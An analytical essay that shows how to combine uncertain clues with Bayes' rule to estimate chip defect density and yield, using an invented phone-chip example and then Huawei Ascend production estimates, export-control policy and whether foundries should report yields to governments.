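An analyst can use Bayes' rule to combine several weak clues about a defect density. In the following invented example, a company sells a 120 mm² phone chip from a new node, and an analyst wants to know the node's defect density, D0. Each clue gives a best estimate and a range that the analyst thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

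### Four kinds of evidence

At a conference, the foundry reported 0.30 defects per cm² on its memory test chip. Under the Poisson model, that density would give the phone chip a yield of 70%. The phone chip's more varied layouts may fail more often, but the foundry has had months to improve the process since it made the test wafers. The analyst keeps 0.30 as the best estimate and allows a factor of two either way.

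The phone chip has eight graphics cores that cover 40 mm² in total. For every 100 full chips, the company sells 16 cheaper ones with one core switched off. The variant-ratio formula gives a D0 of 0.40. If half of the cheaper chips were perfect dies, D0 would be 0.18. If the company scrapped half of its one-fault dies, D0 would be 0.78. Both values are within a factor of 2.2 of 0.40.

The company's gross margin rose by two points in one quarter on steady revenue of $5 billion. That is worth $100 million, or $10 for each of the 10 million phone chips it sold. At $18,000 a wafer and 500 dies per wafer, a die costs $36 before any losses, and a good die costs $36 × exp(1.2 × D0), where D0 is the defect density. Many pairs of earlier and later D0 values would produce the same saving, so the analyst has to guess how far D0 fell and how much of the saving came from better yield. If D0 fell by 20%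 during the quarter and yield produced three-quarters of the $10 saving, D0 is now 0.40. If D0 fell by 10% to 30% and yield produced between half and all of the saving, D0 is now between 0.20 and 0.78. The wafer price and the delay before savings reach the accounts are also guesses, so the analyst allows a factor of three.

Two newspapers report yields of 40% and 42%, each citing industry sources. If these are functional yields, they imply defect densities of 0.76 and 0.72. The analyst allows an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for each.

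Bayes' rule also needs a starting range, based on what the analyst believed before seeing this evidence. A range of 0.10 to 1.6 covers both a process that is maturing well and one in serious trouble.

| Evidence | Best estimate of D0 | 90% range | Weight | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting range | 0.40 | 0.10–1.6 | 0.52 | The node resembles earlier ones |
| Test chip | 0.30 | 0.15–0.60 | 2.08 | The phone chip fails for the same reasons |
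| Product variants | 0.40 | 0.18–0.88 | 1.61 | Most cheaper chips have a real fault |
| Margin change | 0.40 | 0.13–1.2 | 0.83 | Yield caused most of the saving |
| First leak | 0.76 | 0.51–1.15 | 6.08 | 40% is a functional yield |
| Second leak | 0.72 | 0.48–1.08 | 6.08 | 42% is a functional yield from another source |

### The calculation

For every possible D0, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if that D0 were true. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the result is a weighted average. Each piece of evidence has a weight of 1/(ln F)², where F is the factor of error the analyst allowed in either direction. Evidence with a factor of 1.5 therefore gets about three times the weight of evidence with a factor of 2.

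The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each best estimate, multiplies it by that estimate's weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight of 17.2. This gives −0.513, the logarithm of 0.60, which is the combined estimate of D0. The combined factor is exp(1/√17.2), or 1.27, so the 90% range for D0 is 0.47 to 0.76. The phone chip's yield would be between 40% and 57%.

### One leak or two?

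The two leaks supply 71% of the total weight, but both may come from the same person. If they do, the second adds no information, and the analyst should enter a single leak of about 41% with a weight of 6.08. The best estimate of D0 then falls to 0.53, and the range widens to 0.39–0.72.

Sources can also be partly dependent, for example if two reporters spoke to different people who had read the same memo. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally accurate sources whose errors have pairwise correlation r are worth n/(1 + (n − 1) × r) independent sources. With r = 0.5, the two leaks are worth 1.33 independent sources, and the best estimate of D0 is 0.56. Ten articles with r = 0.8 are worth only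 1.22, and adding more articles could never raise that above 1.25.

An outsider can seldom measure r. When two reports give similar figures and neither describes its source, it's safer to count them as one.

### What if nobody knows the test?

Suppose the analyst now counts the leaks as one but doubts that 41% is a functional yield. If the 41% includes only working dies that met the speed limits, and 80% of working dies did, the functional yield was 51% and D0 was 0.56. If only 65% of working dies met the limits, the functional yield was 63% and D0 was 0.38. If the dies were counted after memory repair, D0 would instead be higher than the 41% implies. The analyst moves the leak's best estimate to 0.55 and allows for an error of a factor of two. This lowers the leak's weight to 2.08, the same as the test chip's.

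The combined estimate falls to 0.40, with a range of 0.28 to 0.59, which is a larger change than the one from merging the leaks. The new reading also removes a conflict in the evidence. With the original widths, the test chip and the merged leak would differ this much only about one time in 16, which suggests that one of them measured something else. With the new reading, a gap as large as the one that remains would occur about three times in ten.

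Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor made by SMIC, presented the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted a reported yield of 20%, partly because the reporter might have misunderstood what the source was describing. The main die of the original Ascend 910 measured 456 mm². If the 20% was a functional yield on a die of that size, D0 was 0.35 and a 120 mm² phone chip would have yielded 65%. If the 20% also included packaging losses or speed limits, D0 was lower.

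### From a phone chip to an AI chip

The analyst uses the same defect densities to estimate the yield of an 800 mm² AI chip on the same node. The table gives 90% ranges under the Poisson model.

| Treatment of the leaks | D0 | Yield at 120 mm² | Yield at 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent functional yields | 0.47–0.76 | 40–57% | 0.2–2.3% |
| One functional yield | 0.39–0.72 | 42–62% | 0.3–4.3% |
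| One yield, test unknown | 0.28–0.59 | 49–72% | 0.9–11% |

In the last row, the highest defect density is about twice the lowest. The highest yield is about one and a half times the lowest for the phone chip and 12 times the lowest for the AI chip. An extra 0.1 defects per cm² cuts the phone chip's yield by 11% of its value and the AI chip's by 55%.

Clustering adds to the uncertainty. If the phone chip's yield is still 49% to 72% but defects cluster with α = 2, the AI chip's yield is 7% to 21%. An analyst who doesn't know which model applies can only narrow the AI chip's yield to between about 1% and 21%.

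Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip production, published a calculation of this kind for Huawei. It assumed a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, and derived a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die, which matches the Poisson formula. Assuming 60% would have given 5%, and assuming 80% would have given 27%. Defect clustering with α = 2 would have raised the 12% to 22%. Epoch then compared stacks of two dies, in which both dies must work, and put the phone chip's production advantage at 30-fold. With the same clustering, the advantage would be about tenfold.

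These yields include only perfect dies, but AI chip companies also sell imperfect ones. Suppose identical cores cover 80% of the invented AI chip, and the company can sell any die with up to six faults in its cores if everything else works. With D0 between 0.28 and 0.59, the sellable yield is 36% to 64%. The spare cores narrow the range from twelvefold to less than twofold, but the result now depends on how much of the die has to be perfect. If that share is 40% instead of 20%, the sellable yield is 15% to 41%.

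### How published estimates state their yields

Epoch AI's model of the wafers, packaging and memory used in AI chips assumes that die yields are typically 50% to 85% on advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. It assumes yields of 95% to 99% for the more mature version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Each input has a low, median and high value. The model samples from these ranges 10,000 times, and Epoch AI reports the results with 90% intervals.

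The number of wafers needed is the number of chips divided by the product of dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. With 60 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, a million chips require about 34,000 wafers if the die yield is 50% and about 20,000 if it is 85%. Epoch AI starts its chip counts for Nvidia and AMD from revenue, so a wrong die yield would distort its estimate of wafers used much more than its count of chips sold.

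Epoch AI draws each input independently, so its 90% intervals may still be too narrow if chips from the same foundry share an error in the assumed defect density. Suppose a total consists of four chips in equal volumes, each with a 20% margin of error from yield. The total has a margin of 10% if the errors are independent, but 20% if all four chips share the same error.

Epoch AI also checks its results against other analysts' figures, but the comparisons for individual chip designers cover packaging wafers and memory, not die yields. Some of those analysts may rely on the same industry reports, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Epoch acknowledges that chip designers and TSMC don't disclose the yields it uses and that errors in them carry through to its results. It defines die yield as the fraction of dies that pass testing, which leaves open whether a die with some cores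 switched off counts as a pass.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls its estimates of SMIC's yield on Huawei's chips, and of how that yield will improve, "conservative", and thinks SMIC will very likely exceed them. It also says it assumes lower yields for SMIC than for TSMC, Intel or Samsung. Readers can infer that the estimates are probably too low, but not by how much.

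Combining several conservative assumptions can produce a much more conservative estimate than any one of them would alone. Patel and colleagues also use a conservative figure for SMIC's wafer capacity. Suppose the true yield and the true capacity each have a one-in-ten chance of falling below the assumed value. If the two are independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, actual output has only about a one-in-28 chance of falling below the calculated figure. That figure may be a good estimate of the least SMIC could produce, but it is a poor estimate of the most likely output.

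Academic cost models usually have a different purpose and can often use a single value. *CATCH*, for example, uses what it calls a good defect density for a mature process to compare ways of dividing an 800 mm² chip into smaller dies. This assumption is reasonable for comparing designs, but the resulting yield isn't an estimate for any particular foundry.

### Is the precision false?

The analyst guessed every width in the example, and the formula turned those guesses into a range that looks measured. Engineers inside a foundry can do better because they can count faulty and good components. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* describes a Bayesian method in which the starting belief is equivalent to having already seen *a* faulty components and *b* good ones. If the engineers inspect *n* more and find *k* faulty, the totals become *a* + *k* faulty and *b* + *n* − *k* good. Their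 range narrows because they have inspected more components, while the outside analyst's range narrows with every row added to the table, even though the width in that row is also guessed.

The weighted average also doesn't account for disagreement between the clues, because its width depends only on the weights. The first calculation would have produced the same factor of 1.27 if the leaks had implied a D0 of 7 instead of 0.7, so an analyst has to check separately whether the clues are compatible.

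Overconfidence can cause a larger error than either problem. Suppose the analyst's 90% ranges, including the starting one, contain the true value only half the time. The final range for D0 should then be 0.16 to 1.0 instead of 0.28 to 0.59. The phone chip's yield could be between 30% and 82%, and the AI chip's between 0.03% and 27%.

These are good reasons to distrust the second decimal place, but combining the same clues by intuition also requires weighting them, and nobody else can see the weights. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, note that expert judgement is valuable partly because hard data on many important uncertainties are scarce. Writing down the ranges lets a critic change one and see whether the estimate changes.

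In the last version of the example, removing the margin evidence leaves the best estimate at 0.40 and barely widens the range, to 0.27–0.60, so the analyst could have skipped this part of the work, which was the most laborious. Removing the leak lowers the best estimate to 0.36, and removing the test chip raises it to 0.46. Further research should therefore focus on what the leaked percentage counted and how the foundry measured its test chip.

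Some errors are too large for a reasonable range to cover. If the foundry's 0.30 was a density for each of ten critical layers, the total was 3.0, five times the upper limit of the test-chip range. Widening that range to include 3.0 would make the evidence almost useless under the ordinary reading. It is better to calculate a separate result for each reading and say which is more likely. Epoch AI similarly calls its estimate of the memory chips smuggled to Huawei highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario, not a point estimate.

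## How much do yield errors distort government estimates of AI chip output?

Governments care about yield mainly because it affects how many chips a country can make. To estimate that number from outside, an analyst multiplies four inputs:

good chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

A factory that processes 1,000 wafers a month, each holding 64 large dies, makes 768,000 dies a year. Before packaging losses, about 154,000 of them work at a 20% yield and 384,000 at a 50% yield. If each chip contains two processor dies, the number of chips is half that. An analyst who assumed a 20% yield when the true yield was 50% would underestimate output by a factor of 2.5. The same proportional error in the wafer count would distort the estimate just as much, and for the chips that governments argue about most, the wafer count is at least as uncertain as the yield.

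### The inputs for Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so US officials want to know how many chips China can make itself. Most of the debate is about Huawei's Ascend processors. The Ascend 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two. SMIC makes these dies in China, but Huawei also obtained a large number from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US controls.

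*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the die's area as 665.61 mm² and estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. A source told CSIS that roughly 16 of the 80, or 20%, were fully functional. The Financial Times had just reported a yield of about 40%, which CSIS's industry sources rejected. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that worked with degraded performance. If so, both percentages could describe the same wafers.

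The 20% yield for the Ascend die is at least compatible with the 50% to 70% that CSIS reports for SMIC's phone processors. Under the Poisson model, it implies a 72% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor. A phone processor yield of 50% would imply only about 3% for the Ascend die.

Morgan Stanley expected the Ascend yield to reach 30% by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank also assumed 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 78 dies per wafer.

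Morgan Stanley's wafer count and CSIS's other figures, including a packaging yield of 75%, put annual 910C output at 504,000. The table changes one input at a time. The higher wafer count comes from a scenario by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, and the higher packaging yield comes from Epoch AI.

| Input changed | From | To | 910Cs a year from SMIC's dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 504,000 |
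| Die yield | 20% | 40% | 1,008,000 |
| Wafers a month | 7,000 | 20,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 80% | 538,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 78 | 491,000 |

The dies from TSMC are in addition to this, and SMIC's yield doesn't affect them. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. The difference of 900,000 dies is enough for about 340,000 910Cs after packaging losses.

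Timing errors can be as large as yield errors. CSIS's sources said that SMIC could process 20,000 7 nm wafers a month and aimed for 50,000 by the end of 2025. But an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chips finished in 2025 would have come from wafers started between about May 2024 and April 2025. If capacity rose steadily during 2025, it averaged about 22,000 wafers a month over those 12 months. An analyst who used the year-end target would overestimate the year's output by a factor of 2.3.

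Some published inputs also contain mistakes. Zafar gives Morgan Stanley's 2025 revenue forecast as RMB58.5 million, which is only 1,170 chips at the article's price of RMB50,000 per 910B. The bank presumably meant RMB58.5 billion, or 1.17 million chips. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but that many wafers hold only 1.6 million such dies, including defective ones. They probably meant per year, which is how 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports the estimate.

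### When memory sets the limit

The production formula leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. Huawei's 910C needs eight stacks. If Huawei runs out of HBM, extra processor dies go into storage and a better yield doesn't increase the number of finished chips.

Patel and colleagues expected this to happen. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that these would run out around the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With 7,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply processor dies for 250,000 chips at a yield of just 7.4%, so whether the true yield was 20% or 50% would make no difference to output. Packaging yield would still matter, because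 a failed package wastes its memory too.

Huawei has since partly avoided the shortage by using a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of the Ascend chips made in 2026 use it. These chips are a new model, the 950PR, which has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to improve yield. At the defect density implied by CSIS's 20% yield figure, 400 mm² dies would have a yield of 38%, and each wafer would give about 51 good dies instead of 16.

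That gain assumes an unchanged defect density, but Epoch expects SMIC to make the new dies on the newer N+3 process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that N+3 would have low yields on large AI chips and would not be viable for making them. Huawei put the 950PR on sale anyway, but its being on sale doesn't reveal the yield.

### The 200,000 estimate

The best-known official estimate dates from 12 June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified at a House subcommittee hearing on "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). Kessler said the department's assessment was that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*).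 He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. He also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

Outside estimates for the same year were higher, and those for 2026 vary even more. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reviewed several of these estimates in December 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* gives Bloomberg's figures for Huawei's plans, and Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports a later view attributed to US officials.

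| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Yield assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | – | not stated |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | – | not stated |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 910Cs | about 600,000 910Cs | not stated |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese memory only | "conservative" |
| McGuire | 400,000, or 800,000 in a high case | 1 million, or 2 million in a high case | none, starts from chip counts |
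| US officials, in Tom's Hardware | – | "a few million" 910Cs | not stated |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 80% for packaging; memory sets the total |

Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 estimate "significantly off the mark", but yield alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If the Commerce Department had assumed a yield of 20%, the same wafers could have produced 805,000 chips only at a yield of about 80%, far above any published estimate for SMIC's Ascend dies that year. The official number is also compatible with different yields. SMIC would have needed about 2,800 wafers a month to make 200,000 910Cs at a 20% yield, or 1,400 at 40%, and either is a small part of its capacity.

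The dies from TSMC are a better explanation. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contained just under 2 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million to allow for packaging losses of 25%, fewer than the 2.9 million that TSMC had reportedly supplied. SMIC might therefore have supplied hardly any. Patel and colleagues think it supplied many, but Epoch reports that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies, and McGuire considers it possible that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. The number of finished chips is therefore almost useless as evidence of SMIC's yield.

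Kessler may have meant only chips with dies made in China, in which case his estimate and the estimate of 805,000 could both be right. But if the later estimates are correct, a member of Congress who took his figure as the number of Ascend chips Chinese companies would receive would have underestimated that number by a factor of four.

Those later estimates are not fully independent. Epoch and SemiAnalysis both estimate about 800,000 chips for 2025, but both start from a stockpile of 13 million memory stacks, and Epoch takes some of its other memory figures from SemiAnalysis. McGuire, however, cites SemiAnalysis as estimating only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That is close to Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026, so McGuire may have used an older report or confused the years.

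By December 2025, US officials had moved from expecting a few hundred thousand chips in 2025 to potentially millions in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. An increase from 200,000 to, say, 3 million is fifteenfold. Raising the yield from 20% to 50% would account for a factor of 2.5, so the officials must also have changed their assumptions about wafers or memory, or started counting something else.

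The new estimate was probably too high. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, includes only 430,000 910Cs. In September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Because demand was also growing, this shortage is consistent with almost any level of output.

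### Which export-control arguments depend on the number?

Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia across the whole range of estimates. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and found that it would still have only about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's total computing power in those years. He called these assumptions "very aggressive" and said the first was double the highest public estimate. SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier, but McGuire's conclusion still holds because he had assumed output well above what he believed.

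Other estimates of the gap differ in size, but all are large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that US companies would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated a US advantage of 21 to 49 times for 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, close to the ratio between a 50% and a 20% yield, but Huawei's output would still be only 0.9% to 2.3% of the US total.

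Epoch estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Better yields could not close this gap. Even if SMIC's yield rose from 20% to 100%, the same wafers would give only five times as many good dies, and Huawei would need five times as much memory to use them.

The effect of selling American chips to China depends heavily on Huawei's output. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, partly because officials thought Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The Carnegie Endowment puts the H200's performance about 30% above that of Huawei's 910C, so the 3 million H200s in McGuire's scenario for 2026 would equal about 3.9 million 910Cs. If Huawei could make only 300,000 910Cs that year, the imports would provide 13 times as much computing power as its own production. If it could make 3 million, they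 would provide 1.3 times as much, and a supporter of the sales could argue more plausibly that refusing them would achieve little.

Even if the high estimate is right, it is unclear whether imports would replace Chinese chips or add to them. IFP argues that imports would add to the supply, because Huawei's peak output would still fall well short of Chinese demand. Huawei's admission in September 2026 supports this view. But the case for large sales has hardly been tested. FDD (2026) reports that in July Kessler confirmed the sale of only "a small quantity" of H200s.

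Yield also affects which controls are worth tightening. According to CSIS, a shortage of inspection and measurement machines is an important reason for SMIC's low yield. If processor dies limit output, restricting those machines further would directly reduce the number of Ascend chips produced. If memory is the limit, as Patel and colleagues argue, controls on memory and the tools to make it would do more. The limit may change, because Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 and notes that SMIC's wafer output could become the constraint if chips have more processing power per unit of memory.

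### What governments can find out

The US government can't require SMIC to report its yields. It could learn them from an informant or an intercepted message, but no official has published an estimate of Ascend output along with the yield it was based on. CSIS argues that the Commerce Department needs more help from the intelligence agencies, as it had during the Cold War. The bureau that enforces export controls had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in early 2025, and chips are one of many technologies it covers.

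Governments have better access to the other inputs. TSMC knows how many Ascend dies it made, US and allied toolmakers know which machines they shipped, and memory makers have records too. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. An official with these records could remove some of the largest errors in the estimate without knowing SMIC's yield.

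The US government has more direct methods with companies that operate in the United States or want its money. In its 2021 supply-chain request, the government asked mainly about inventories, orders, delivery times and customers. Answering was voluntary, although the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she could compel companies that did not cooperate. Samsung and SK Hynix handed over only the minimum. The Defense Production Act lets the government conduct compulsory surveys of US industry and protects confidential answers.

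The 2023 subsidy applications asked for expected yields as part of a financial forecast. Officials wanted the forecast to judge how much public money a project needed, and they wanted a share of the profits if a large project did much better than forecast. This gave applicants opposite incentives, because a low expected yield would make a subsidy look more necessary, while a high one would let a company earn more before it had to share any profit.

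The Korean companies' objection was strongest for foundries that charge by the wafer, because forecasting a foundry's revenue then requires the number of wafers and the price, but not the yield. For a memory maker, or for Intel when it makes its own processors, revenue depends on the number of good dies. The government could have asked for yields only where they affected the forecast. Despite the objection, Samsung accepted an award of up to $4.7 billion in December 2024. Neither Samsung nor the government has published what yield figures, if any, Samsung provided.

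The Commerce Department pays these awards in stages as companies reach agreed milestones, but no published award appears to include a yield target. A milestone for starting production would reveal little about yield.

Even the US government's stake in Intel may not have improved its access to yield data. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company in return for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or special information rights. The deal also removed the profit-sharing terms and project milestones from Intel's earlier subsidy, so the government lost some of its reasons to ask about yields. Officials may still hear informally about yields on Intel's 18A process, but no public evidence shows that they have better figures than the conflicting ones in the press, or that yield data has changed any decision on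 subsidies or export controls.

### Should foundries have to report their yields?

The case for compulsory, confidential reporting is that governments are spending billions on factories whose output they can't predict. Suppose a new American factory processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 AI dies on each. It would make 7.2 million good dies a year at a 50% yield and 11.5 million at 80%. A government planning for a blockade of Taiwan would want to know which figure was closer. Regular reports under one definition would also let officials compare factories, which outsiders can't do with the figures they have now.

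Companies reply that a government may fail to keep the data secret. CSIS notes that Chinese intelligence services hacked the email accounts of Raimondo and other US officials in 2023, apparently looking for information about export controls. A central collection of every leading foundry's yields would be an attractive target.

The Intel stake gives Samsung and TSMC another reason to object, because they would be handing their yield data to a large shareholder of a competitor. Strictly separating the officials who manage the shares from those who collect the data would reduce the risk, but the companies would have to trust an arrangement they could not inspect.

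If foundries reported how many good dies they shipped, the government could answer most questions about supply, at less commercial risk than if they reported yields. Customers already know how many chips they receive, and nobody can calculate the yield from the number of good dies without also knowing the number of wafers. The government could collect totals by process and broad type of chip, without customer names. It would still need yields to forecast the output of a factory that had just started production. It could require yield reports in the subsidy contract for each new factory, specify the die and the test, and end the requirement once output was steady.
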